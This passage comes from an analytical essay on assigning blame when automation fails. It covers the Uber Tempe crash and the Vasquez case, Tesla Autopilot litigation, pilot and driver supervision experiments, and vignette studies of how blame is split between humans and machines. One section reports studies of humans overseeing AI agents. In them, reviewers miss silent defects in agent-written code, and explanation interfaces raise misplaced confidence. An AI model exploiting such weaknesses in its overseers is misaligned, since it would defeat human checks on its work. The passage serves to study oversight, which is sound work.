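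The statement of probable cause does not list the driving system's behavior among the causes. The changing classifications, the braking delay and the disabled Volvo brakes appear elsewhere in the report, as risks that Uber managed badly. An accident database that included only the probable cause would therefore attribute the crash to a distracted driver.

The same evidence could support a different ranking of the failures. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe, and Volvo's simulation suggests that the factory brakes would have done so too. Herzberg would probably have lived if either safeguard had worked, so this comparison doesn't justify ranking one failure above the other. The difference is that Vasquez broke a rule, while the braking software, like the autopilot on Flight 447, worked as its makers intended.

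The NTSB's report begins with a notice that the board does not assign blame, and federal law keeps such reports out of civil suits for damages. According to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019), when NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt opened the board's meeting on the crash, he called the actions of the system and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem", meaning Uber's safety culture.

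Some of the trade press followed Sumwalt rather than the formal wording. The headline of METRO Magazine's *'Inadequate safety culture' to blame for Uber's automated vehicle crash* (2019) presented a contributing factor as the main one, and ISHN likewise treated the company's culture as the main cause. In the days after the crash, Elish had seen the coverage turn quickly to the operator. By the end of 2019, that early story was not the only one in print, though a few trade headlines can't show what the public came to believe.

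### The prosecution of Vasquez

Soon after the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber "would likely not be at fault" and did not rule out charges against the operator. Elish quotes the interview, which took place about two months before the NTSB disclosed in its preliminary report that the Volvo's automatic braking had been off.

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber on a safety campaign, so it passed the case to neighboring Yavapai County. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, wrote that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. She gave no reasons, and recommended that the police get an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat could have seen. The NTSB released its final report, which included evidence on staffing and oversight, eight months later.

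The case then went back to the local prosecutors. On August 27, 2020, a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. On July 28, 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Under Arizona law, endangerment means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. Prosecutors do not have to show that the defendant caused a death. Vasquez's conviction therefore establishes that she created a danger, but not how far she, the software or her employer caused Herzberg's death. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury weighed the evidence about Uber. A civil jury might have, but Uber settled with Herzberg's family, according to FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*.

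### Whether agreeing to watch settles the matter

Vasquez can easily seem to have deserved her punishment, or a harsher one. Uber paid her to watch the road, and she didn't. She had completed three weeks of training, which covered jaywalkers, the limits of the driving system and the ban on phones. She had driven that route 73 times with the system on. The NTSB ruled out fatigue and ignorance of the system as factors. Matthias would excuse an operator who cannot predict or check what a machine does, but Vasquez could see the road for herself, and her job existed because the machine was unpredictable.

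Complacency does not fully excuse her either, because starting a television show is a deliberate act, unlike a drift in attention. The NTSB is not quite consistent on this point. It describes a 26.5-second look at the console, earlier in the trip on the same stretch of road, as deliberate distraction, but it also calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Both descriptions could be right, since 73 uneventful runs could make watching a television show seem harmless.

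Uber's emergency plan relied on the operator to notice the hazard unprompted and take over, though the company had good reason to doubt that operators would do so reliably. The NTSB cites research on air traffic control, aviation crashes and industrial monitoring, and concludes that people are "very poor" at watching automation for failures. They do worse as the system gets better, because there are fewer failures to keep them alert. Uber also had its own evidence of inattention, having caught 18 operators on their phones.

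Vasquez accepted a duty when she took the job, but Uber still had a duty to plan for operators who would fail at theirs. Similarly, a hospital that left one nurse in charge of a ward overnight and never checked on her could not escape responsibility for a patient's death just by producing her contract.

A more careful operator would probably have saved Herzberg that night, which is a good reason to blame Vasquez. But there is also good reason to blame Uber, which had 254 operators in Tempe and hardly checked on them. Over enough nights, one of them was likely to be looking at a phone when the software failed.

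Limited control fits Vasquez least well of the three conditions for a moral crumple zone. She had no say over the software, the staffing or the Volvo's brakes, but she had a clear view, working controls and enough time to react. The insurance employee with eight seconds per letter had nothing comparable. Vasquez had almost no control left by the time she looked up, mainly because she had been looking away from the road.

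The Uber safety operator was most clearly given too much of the blame in the criminal courts, where she was the only defendant. The NTSB listed her failings first among the causes of the crash, but it spread responsibility much more widely.

It is doubtful that blaming Vasquez shielded Uber. The company escaped prosecution, but the investigation exposed its failings, and Arizona's governor suspended its testing in the state eight days after the crash. Polk also cleared Uber 17 months before the grand jury indicted Vasquez, so the indictment cannot have protected it from prosecution, although the early focus on the operator may have helped. Vasquez's case shows how a criminal prosecution can hold one person responsible for a crash with many causes, but she is a poor example of a powerless operator.

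### Tesla drivers

Tesla's Autopilot puts ordinary customers in a position like Vasquez's, though they are neither paid nor trained for it. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, while the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over. Elish quotes Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, on a 2015 version of the software. He said it was almost good enough for drivers to take their hands off the wheel, then said they must keep their hands on it.

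In December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad's Model S left a freeway in Gardena, California, with Autopilot on, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing the two people in it. Los Angeles County prosecutors charged him with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. He pleaded no contest, and in June 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years of probation. At an earlier hearing, a Tesla engineer had testified that the car's sensors registered a hand on the wheel. The data also showed that he had not braked in the six minutes before the crash. A driver can keep a hand on the wheel without watching the road, so the sensors could not confirm that he was paying attention.

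Like Vasquez, Riad could have braked and was the only one prosecutors charged. His claim to limited control is no stronger than hers, although Tesla had not trained or supervised him. Sometimes a driver has no such claim. In a Texas case, a Tesla driver crashed into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. If so, it would be correct to blame the driver for the car's speed.

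### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla.

Tesla usually defended itself by blaming the driver. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that this defense worked in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking. A driver who sues Tesla has to explain his own inattention, but Benavides and Angulo were bystanders who had never agreed to supervise the car. The judge let their main claims about defects in Autopilot go to a jury.

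The plaintiffs argued that the car should have restricted where drivers could use Autopilot, used a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and braked automatically for obstacles outside the lane. Their case did not depend on showing that Autopilot had steered badly. They argued that Tesla had sold a system that drivers would foreseeably stop supervising and had done too little about it. The NTSB made a similar complaint about Uber.

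In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee 67 percent. The jury valued the losses at roughly $129 million, but in Florida a defendant in such a case generally pays only for its own percentage of the fault. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was therefore $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, as Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports.

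Under Florida law, jurors in civil cases divide fault by assigning percentages that add up to 100, and they can give a share to someone who is not a defendant. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, but the jury could still assign him two-thirds of the fault. The plaintiffs only had to show that their claims were more likely true than not.

A criminal court decides whether the prosecution has proved a particular charge against a particular defendant beyond a reasonable doubt, and does not assign percentages of blame. Evidence about Uber could have helped Vasquez's lawyers argue for an acquittal or a lighter sentence, but even a jury that thought Uber was mostly to blame could not have convicted the company, because it had not been charged.

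Criminal law can also hold companies responsible, as when the Paris appeal court convicted two over Flight 447. Arizona prosecutors charged only the operator because they decided there was no basis for charging Uber. Civil plaintiffs have more reason to pursue the company, since they need a defendant who can pay, and Tesla can pay far more than McGee. The jury's 33 percent is therefore not a neutral measure of Tesla's fault, but it is the only figure a court produced in any of these road cases. It shows that jurors could hold a driver mainly responsible and still assign part of the blame to the manufacturer.

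Business groups that support Tesla think the jury went too far. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) points out that McGee was steering with one hand and pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features. It argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that the missing features were not standard in the industry. Braking for obstacles outside the lane could also make cars stop for hazards that aren't there, the same worry that led Uber to delay its braking. The brief adds that large verdicts like this one would discourage companies from introducing safety technology.

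McGee's foot on the accelerator is the strongest of these points and a good reason to give him the larger share of the blame. The argument from industry custom is weaker for the driver-monitoring camera, because custom is a poor guide to what is reasonable if a whole industry is slow to act on a known problem. In 2017, two years before McGee dropped his phone, the NTSB responded to a fatal 2016 crash of a Tesla on Autopilot in Williston, Florida, by recommending that makers of such systems find better ways to sense whether drivers were paying attention.

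The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the $200 million in punitive damages has no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But the jury's percentages divide responsibility for the crash, whereas punitive damages punish a defendant's own conduct. A company can behave very badly and still have caused only a third of a particular harm. The size of the award is easier to attack. It is nearly five times Tesla's compensatory damages. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to cut it to three times those damages if it doesn't throw out the verdict. That would reduce it to about $128 million.

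Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to set aside the verdict or order a new trial, but she upheld the verdict in February 2026. An appeal is pending before the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), whose latest entry is the briefs of July 9, 2026.

Few other juries may get to divide the fault. In September 2026 Tesla settled, on confidential terms, a suit over a 2023 crash in California in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a parked fire truck, killing the driver and badly injuring his brother. The judge had called the name "Autopilot" misleading and had allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to go forward. 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) describes a pattern of such settlements shortly before trial, including one in June 2026 over the death of a pedestrian. Families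 get their money sooner when Tesla settles, but no jury decides how much of the fault was the driver's and how much was Tesla's.

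## Experiments on how well people supervise automation

Jurors who divide the fault for a crash must judge what the driver could have done, because an operator does not deserve blame for a harm that no reasonable person in her position could have prevented. Experimenters have studied what people in that position can do by having pilots, drivers and, more recently, users of AI agents supervise automation, and recording what they missed and how fast they reacted.

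### The tasks that automation leaves behind

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) described how engineers who distrust human operators automate whatever they can and leave the operators the rest. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where the remaining tasks were usually to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed.

An operator who takes over from an automated system has had little practice, because the system has been doing the work. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the work is harder than normal. She also lacks a feel for the current state of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to see what the process was doing, but an operator who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

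Companies install a computer because it can use more information, faster, than a person can, so the person supervising it can't check its decisions as it makes them, only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". At one plant she knew of, the night shift switched the process to manual control unless managers were there.

She bases her argument on other people's studies, not on experiments of her own. Later researchers have tested parts of the argument, and their results help separate four problems: declining vigilance, complacency, loss of situation awareness and loss of skill.

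### Four ways supervision fails

The longer a person watches for something rare, the less she notices. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this decline in vigilance after British radar operators missed German submarines in the Second World War. Bainbridge cited his work to support her claim that nobody can keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it.

In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) had 16 Boeing 747 pilots monitor simulated descents and make a routine callout for each assigned altitude. The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts, or 25 percent, and only one pilot made them all. They did no worse at the end of a watch than at the start. The watches averaged 16.5 minutes, too short to rule out a decline over hours, although in laboratory tests most of the decline usually comes within the first 15 minutes. Interruptions did hurt their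 performance. Pilots made 82 percent of their callouts when they were doing nothing else, but 42 percent when they were talking or operating equipment. Answering air traffic control is part of a pilot's job, so some of these pilots missed callouts because they were doing other required work.

The NTSB faulted Uber for not guarding against complacency, which comes from a system's good record and not from time on watch. In *Thoughts in Flight*, Casner and Schooler (2014) asked 18 pilots every two minutes what they were thinking about as they flew a simulated descent into New York. When the flight was going to plan, 21 percent of the pilots' thoughts had nothing to do with it, compared with 7 percent when they were missing an assigned altitude or speed. Using more automation did not itself make them daydream more. Pilots who handed over more of the descent spent 56 percent of their thoughts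 on planning ahead and similar matters, compared with 29 percent for those who handed over less. The pilots knew that an experimenter was sitting behind them, so their minds may wander more on a real flight.

Situation awareness is knowing what is happening around you, such as where the other cars are and what they are about to do. A driver can have her hands back on the wheel and still lack it. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles on takeovers, the moments when a human must resume control. They note that drivers get physically ready in about the same time whatever the traffic, but their first deliberate steering or braking can take much longer. In one experiment listed in the review, by Körber and colleagues, younger drivers with no other task took an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy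 traffic. They presumably spent the extra time working out what the other cars were doing, though reaction times alone can't prove it. Casner and Schooler cite more direct tests, in which pilots using automation failed to answer basic questions about their situation or did not know where they were.

To check whether pilots had lost skills, experimenters had the 16 pilots from Casner and Schooler's study fly extra segments with some of the automation off. Most could still steer accurately by their instruments, but keeping track of the flight without the navigation computer was harder. Seven were off by two nautical miles or more in judging the point at which a pilot who can't see the runway must abandon the landing. Only one pilot finished the exercise without a significant error.

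The experimenters also blocked the airspeed sensors, much as ice did on Flight 447. All 16 pilots said something was wrong, yet 15 followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, the correct response, but half of the pilots set off the warning four or more times. The Flight 447 crew got close to a stall as most of these pilots did, but its copilot then kept pulling back, which was unusual. The comparison is rough because the second pilot in the simulator was told not to help. The test also had no comparison group of pilots who mostly fly by hand, so it can't show how much of the difficulty came from automation.

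### How far a car travels during a takeover

Researchers usually time a takeover from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate action, such as pressing the brake past 10 percent of its travel. Takeovers averaged 2.72 seconds in 520 cases from the literature that Liang and colleagues cite, and 1.14 seconds in 1,143 cases from four vehicle manufacturers.

Average takeover times hide how slowly some drivers respond. Eriksson and Stanton tested 26 people at a simulated 70 mph, asking them to take back control at random moments in ordinary motorway traffic (Claims Journal, 2017). The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026). They had no reason to hurry because nothing dangerous was happening, but a car at that speed travels about 800 meters in 25.7 seconds.

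If a driver takes three seconds to respond to a takeover request, a car traveling at 17 meters per second (about 38 mph) covers 51 meters before she acts. If she then brakes hard, at 7 meters per second squared, she needs another 21 meters to stop. In this example, the request comes as soon as the hazard is visible, so whether she can avoid it depends on how far away it is at that moment.

| Hazard becomes visible at | Takeover in 3 seconds | Takeover in 1.14 seconds |
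|---|---|---|
| 30 meters | Hits it at full speed, 17 m/s | Hits it at about 12 m/s |
| 60 meters | Hits it at about 13 m/s | Stops 20 meters short |
| 100 meters | Stops 28 meters short | Stops 60 meters short |

At 30 meters, even the quick driver hits the hazard. At 60 meters, the outcome depends on how ready the driver was, and at 100 meters both drivers have room to spare. On the road in Tempe, the officer who was expecting to see a colleague saw the colleague from 194 meters away. The simulator experiment in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) gave drivers about the same distance, since it asked them to take over seven seconds before a collision at 100 km/h. Seven seconds is plenty for an average driver but far too little for the slowest of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers. If the car fails to detect the hazard, it makes no request, and the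 driver must first notice the danger herself.

Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads, in cars that steer and control their speed while the driver supervises. In 2,031 of the cases they analyzed, the car was gaining on the one ahead when the system switched off. For these cases, they measured the time left before a collision at the current closing speed. In 78.5 percent of them, the minimum was lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the minimum came on average about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. A crash at that point would happen with the human formally in control, although the dangerous approach had begun under automation.

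These figures don't show that the automation caused the danger. Drivers often take over because they are getting too close, and a car keeps closing the gap until the brakes take effect. A fairer test would compare these approaches with similar ones by people driving unaided.

### People overseeing AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks that take many steps, such as writing a program or finding a price on the web, and a person often checks the result. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 74 percent of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

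In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people supervise an agent that writes code. They gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python six programming tasks each to do with the agent. In two of the six, the code contained a silent defect, a mistake that the automatic checks didn't catch. The instructions warned participants that code could pass the checks and still be wrong. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 79 percent of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

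The participants had more time than the insurer's employee, who had eight seconds to decide. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes when they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes when they caught it. Some could probably have caught more by checking longer, though part of the difference may be time spent fixing what they found.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that explained a web-browsing agent's work by listing the requirements of each task and the assumptions the agent had made, with links to the evidence. Twelve employees of a technology company judged the agent's answers with this interface and with a plainer one. The new interface cut the average time to reject a wrong answer from 271 seconds to 230. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 73 to 77 percent. When people accepted a wrong answer, their confidence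 rose from 3.6 on a seven-point scale with the plainer interface to 4.8 with the new one. A study of 12 people could easily miss a modest gain in accuracy, but the rise in misplaced confidence is worrying.

In an earlier round with simpler designs, several participants accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable. This resembles automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice over other evidence, which can also mislead clinicians. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) began as a study of trust but changed focus when the data showed that participants had not read every explanation in detail.

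Alerts worked better, at least for the failures they covered. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants readily recognized that code was faulty when the automatic checks failed and a comment pointed to the problem. Seeing such a failure may have made them more careful only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it needs to be replicated.

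The evidence on training is mixed. Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the silent defects and beginners 17 percent, though each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent. Everyone got this feedback, so practice alone may explain some of the gain. Among the 747 pilots, those who said they practiced dealing with puzzling instrument readings handled the instrument failures no better than the others.

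### Which remedies help

After the Tempe crash, Uber installed cameras that track drivers' eyes. These cameras can detect when a driver looks at a phone, but not whether a driver looking in the right place is thinking about what she sees. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded gaze with smart glasses and found that it didn't reliably predict who would catch a defect, while time on the task was a much better predictor.

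Shorter shifts can reduce fatigue and the decline in vigilance, but they can't prevent the misses that come from interruptions. Pilots in Casner and Schooler's study missed a quarter of their callouts in watches of about 15 minutes. Uber later limited time in the driver's seat to four hours. Bainbridge thought people could stay attentive to a quiet control panel for only half an hour, although a road gives a driver more to look at.

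Adding a second operator doesn't guarantee that someone will notice a problem. An airliner that crashed in San Francisco in 2013 had more than the usual two pilots in the cockpit, and Casner and Schooler point out that none of them noticed the falling airspeed on an instrument in plain view. But when a colleague catches a mistake, there is usually no accident to investigate. Flight 447 crashed even though the second copilot noticed the climb.

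A second checker may be more useful if they look for different things than the first. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a human worked with a team of AI agents. The human detected 12, 12 and 26 percent of the errors that one group of agents made. Other agents also caught errors, often from code and logs, while the human was better placed to notice results that made no physical sense.

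Liang and colleagues conclude that drivers take over from automation more successfully when they have somewhat more time than they need, but less successfully when they have far too much, partly because they may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

Bainbridge recommended that operators run the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or at least practice on a simulator. She also wanted alarms to handle the monitoring. Three decades later, Schooler similarly suggested in *Mission Impossible?*, a UCSB news article, that technology could now take over the monitoring. Bainbridge had already recognized the problem that somebody still has to notice when the alarm fails.

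Companies can also buy systems that need less supervision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's.

### Supervisors who cannot succeed

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that to intervene, a supervisor needs both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the power to change it. Some supervisors can't have both, whatever help they get. For example, a driver who first sees a hazard at 30 meters can't stop in time, even with training or a second person watching. Bainbridge wanted an automatic response to failures that develop within a few seconds. If engineers couldn't provide a reliable one and the consequences of failure were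 unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

Designers can also take away a supervisor's power while trying to make a system safer. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, analyzed data from 274 people who oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The software offered them six, four, two or only one action, and the right action was always included in the first nine emergencies. Accuracy improved only for the people with a single action, who also felt less responsible when the drone crashed. They could still refuse the action, but refusing would not have saved the drone, so their supervision did not make it safer.

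The programmers who missed silent defects were in a better position to catch them, because they had the code, the requirements and time to test. The pilots are harder to judge, because any of them could have made any single callout, yet 15 of the 16 missed at least one. An airline can reasonably expect pilots to try to make every callout, but its safety plan shouldn't assume that they will succeed.

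Investigators could tell these cases apart by giving other trained people the same task, with the same information and time. If nearly all of them fail, the operator does not deserve the blame. The investigators could then repeat the test with better support. The insurer's employee would probably pass if she had the policy on her screen and two minutes per letter, so the fault lies with the managers who gave her neither. If people still fail with every reasonable form of support, the supervisor is one in name only, and the company should not count her as a safeguard.

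## Experiments on whom people blame

People may blame an operator for a harm she could hardly have prevented, either because they don't know how little she could do or because they don't think it matters. Psychologists study such judgments with short invented stories, called vignettes, about accidents and other harms. They write versions of a story that differ in a single detail and randomly assign each participant one to read. Participants then rate how much each party is to blame, usually from 0 to 100. If the average ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the researchers attribute the difference to that detail.

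In a vignette, a researcher can replace a human operator with a second computer by changing a sentence, then measure how blame shifts. Nobody can rerun a real accident this way, so we can't test whether the public would have been harder on Uber after the Tempe crash if a second computer had been in place of Vasquez.

### When the driver and the car both fail

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2020) makes much the same comparison using written stories. The stories involve shared control, in which a human and a machine divide one task and either may fail to act. Each car has a primary driver, who drives, and a secondary driver, who watches and should step in if the primary driver makes a mistake. With Tesla's Autopilot, the machine is the primary driver and the human is the secondary driver. Toyota's Guardian,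 which can override a human driver in an emergency, reverses these roles. For comparison, the study also includes imaginary cars with two human drivers or two machine drivers.

In every scenario, the car kills a pedestrian in one of two ways. In a "bad intervention", the primary driver is on a safe course and the secondary driver swerves into the pedestrian. In a "missed intervention", the primary driver is on course to hit the pedestrian and the secondary driver does nothing, so both have made a mistake. The Tempe crash was a missed intervention.

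In the first study, 786 people each read one story of each kind about one type of car. They rated how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death, and the researchers analyzed the two ratings together. After a bad intervention, the driver who swerved scored about 64 points higher than the one who didn't, with no reliable difference between humans and machines that swerved. After a missed intervention, however, humans scored 16.9 points higher than machines for the same failure.

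Much of that gap arises because people blame a machine less when a human is involved. A machine that was driving scored 68.0 when its backup was another machine and 57.2 when its backup was a human who also did nothing. A backup machine scored 53.4 when a human was driving. In the second study, a car with no human driver scored 75.6. The machine scored 59.5 when it was driving with a human backup and 48.5 when it was the backup for a human driver.

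This is good evidence of shielding, one of the three conditions for a moral crumple zone. The machine did the same thing in each story, and people blamed it less when a human had failed alongside it. The finding is weaker evidence that the human got too much blame. Participants rated each driver separately, so less blame for the machine did not have to mean more for the human, and the researchers did not vary the human's ability to react.

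### From 17 points to under 3

In all five studies by Awad and colleagues, humans received higher blame ratings than machines after missed interventions, though the size of the gap varied widely.

| Study | Stories | Participants analyzed | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear mistakes, two drivers | 786 online workers | 16.9 |
| 2 | Clear mistakes, shared control | 382 online workers | 17.5 |
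| 3 | Dilemmas: hit five people or one | 389 online workers | 3.6 |
| 4 | Clear mistakes, written up as news articles | 375 online workers | 10.7 |
| 5 | Same as Study 4 | 2,000 people representative of the US | 2.6 |

Awad and colleagues don't explain the variation, but the designs suggest some reasons. In Study 3, a driver who missed the chance to intervene stayed on course and killed five people instead of swerving and killing one. Many people would hesitate to call that a mistake, and a German ethics commission on automated driving has rejected such trade-offs between victims. Participants accordingly blamed everyone less. The baseline score for a machine driver was about 36, compared with about 60 in the first two studies, which left less room for a gap.

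The drop from Study 4 to Study 5 is more important, because the stories and questions were the same. Chance is unlikely to explain it, since the standard errors give a 95 percent range of roughly 6 to 15 points for the gap in Study 4 and 1 to 4 for the gap in Study 5. But the participants differed. Study 4 used workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, while the polling company YouGov matched Study 5's 2,000 participants to the American population. The wider public was about five points harder on the machine and three points easier on the human. Mechanical Turk workers may be younger or fonder of technology than other Americans, but this can't be checked because the researchers collected no demographic data in Study 4.

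Awad and colleagues warn that juries will tend to let manufacturers off when both drivers err, and that federal safety standards may have to compensate. The best estimate of the effect among people who actually sit on juries is 2.6 points out of 100, which only weakly supports that warning. Study 5 also had no car driven by machines alone, so it doesn't show whether a human's presence lowers the machine's score among the general public as it did among online workers.

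They also note that the public may be hard on the manufacturer when a human is driving safely and the machine overrides her. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes were roughly like this, and the blame did move to Boeing.

### Drivers who had little chance to react

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) varied the driver's ability to take over. They recruited 250 people with driving licenses and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. In their story, a car drives itself without trouble for a long time, then encounters an unfamiliar situation and prompts its driver, Robyn, to take over immediately. Robyn fails to, and the car crashes.

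In one of the five versions, Robyn had been watching the road throughout. In the other four, Robyn had been distracted, for a short or a long time, and either on purpose (looking for a podcast, reading the news) or not (thinking about dinner, daydreaming about a holiday). Participants rated how aware Robyn was, how able Robyn was to take control, and how responsible Robyn, the car and its manufacturer were for the crash.

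Participants understood that distraction made Robyn less aware and less able to take over, yet they held a distracted Robyn more responsible. The increase was about 10 points in the researchers' statistical model, though the margin of error runs from almost nothing to more than 20. Participants did not shift responsibility to the manufacturer or the car, which scored about 56 and 65 points below the driver in the model. Neither gap changed reliably with how distracted Robyn was.

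Blaming the driver is defensible in the podcast and news cases, because a driver who chooses to look away is at fault for being unable to react. The case against Vasquez rested on the same reasoning. Blame is harder to defend when the driver's mind wandered, because minds wander readily when automation is working well, as Casner and Schooler found with pilots in a simulator. Participants treated the two kinds of distraction alike.

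The attentive Robyn is the closest of the five to a moral crumple zone. This driver did everything the car's maker asked and still got far more of the responsibility than the maker. Participants may have assumed that anyone watching the road can take over at once, which the takeover experiments contradict. Beckers and colleagues deliberately told them nothing about that research, and 201 of the 250 people they recruited rarely or never drove a partly automated car. If participants were mistaken about what drivers can do, better information might change their ratings, but nobody had tested this when the study came out.

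The participants' explanations suggest that telling people how hard it is to supervise an automated car might not be enough to make them blame the driver less. Many wrote that the driver was supposed to supervise, had chosen to use such a car, or should have known from the manual what to expect. These are arguments about duty, and a person can accept them while knowing that the duty is hard to fulfill. The few participants who mentioned human limits, such as slow reactions, did hold the driver less responsible.

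With only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a modest effect. Within its margin of error, a driver who seemed 50 points less able could get about 11 points less responsibility. The driver would still be held much more responsible than the manufacturer.

### Cars that drive alone

Other experiments seem to show the opposite. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) reports two studies, with 198 and 317 participants, in which people read several stories about a driver whose mistake caused a crash. The driver was a human for some participants and a machine for others. In both studies, participants blamed the machine more than the human for the same mistakes. However, the difference was small, and in the second study it was statistically reliable for only two of the five stories.

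Differences in study design explain most of the apparent conflict. Franklin and colleagues had participants judge one driver, alone in control of the car. Awad and colleagues mainly compared a human and a machine that had both failed in the same car. People can hold a machine to a higher standard than a human when each drives alone, and still blame the machine less when a human who should have stepped in is also there. In Awad and colleagues' second study, the machine's score dropped from 75.6 to 59.5 when it had a human backup, which fits this account.

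If so, a company has an unfortunate reason to keep a person at the wheel. She may do little for safety, because automation is hard to supervise, but she would reduce the blame that falls on the company's machine. No one has shown that companies choose their designs for this reason.

Franklin and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the road situation. In the second study, average blame for humans and machines combined fell from about 73 points per story in simple situations to 61 in unfamiliar ones and 47 in complex ones. People therefore do make allowances for difficulty. Beckers and colleagues detected no such allowance when the difficulty lay in the driver's own state after a long period of automation. Perhaps people readily excuse a driver for a hard road but think she controls her attention.

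### Where the AI's share goes

A court can't assign fault to a machine, since only a person or an organization can be liable. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked what happens to the blame people would have given an AI system if they could. In a preregistered experiment, 199 Americans acted as mock jurors. Each judged two of four cases involving generative AI: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of data. In the manuscript case, an editor gave an author's unpublished work to an AI system, which later disclosed it.

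The jurors first divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the user of the AI, the company that deployed it, and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that the AI was not a legal person and could bear no fault, and asked them to divide the 100 percent again among the other three.

About 36 percent of the jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one case. They did so in nearly 40 percent of the judgments about the manuscript and the lost data, where the company had contributed to the harm, but in only 16 percent for the kidnapping and 10 percent for the diet. In total, 97 judgments included AI fault that had to be reassigned in the second round. Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when that fault goes to the victim or the user instead of the company.

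To measure leakage, they had to decide what a division without leakage would look like, and they used two benchmarks. Under the first, the company takes over the AI's whole share, much as an employer answers for an employee. If the AI's share was *a*, then

leakage = *a* − (the rise in the company's share).

Under the second, each party's share grows in proportion, so that the three add up to 100 again. American law usually divides the share of a bankrupt defendant among the others in this way. If the company's share was *d* in the first round and *d′* in the second, then

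leakage = 100*d* / (100 − *a*) − *d′*.

Three jurors in the manuscript case each began by assigning 10 percent of the blame to the victim, 35 percent to the user, 40 percent to the company and 15 percent to the AI, but their later divisions differed from one another.

| Second division | Victim | User | Company | Leakage if the company should take it all | Leakage beyond proportional growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
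| First juror | 10 | 35 | 55 | 0 | None |
| Second juror | 12 | 41 | 47 | 8 | About 0 |
| Third juror | 25 | 45 | 30 | 25 | 17 |

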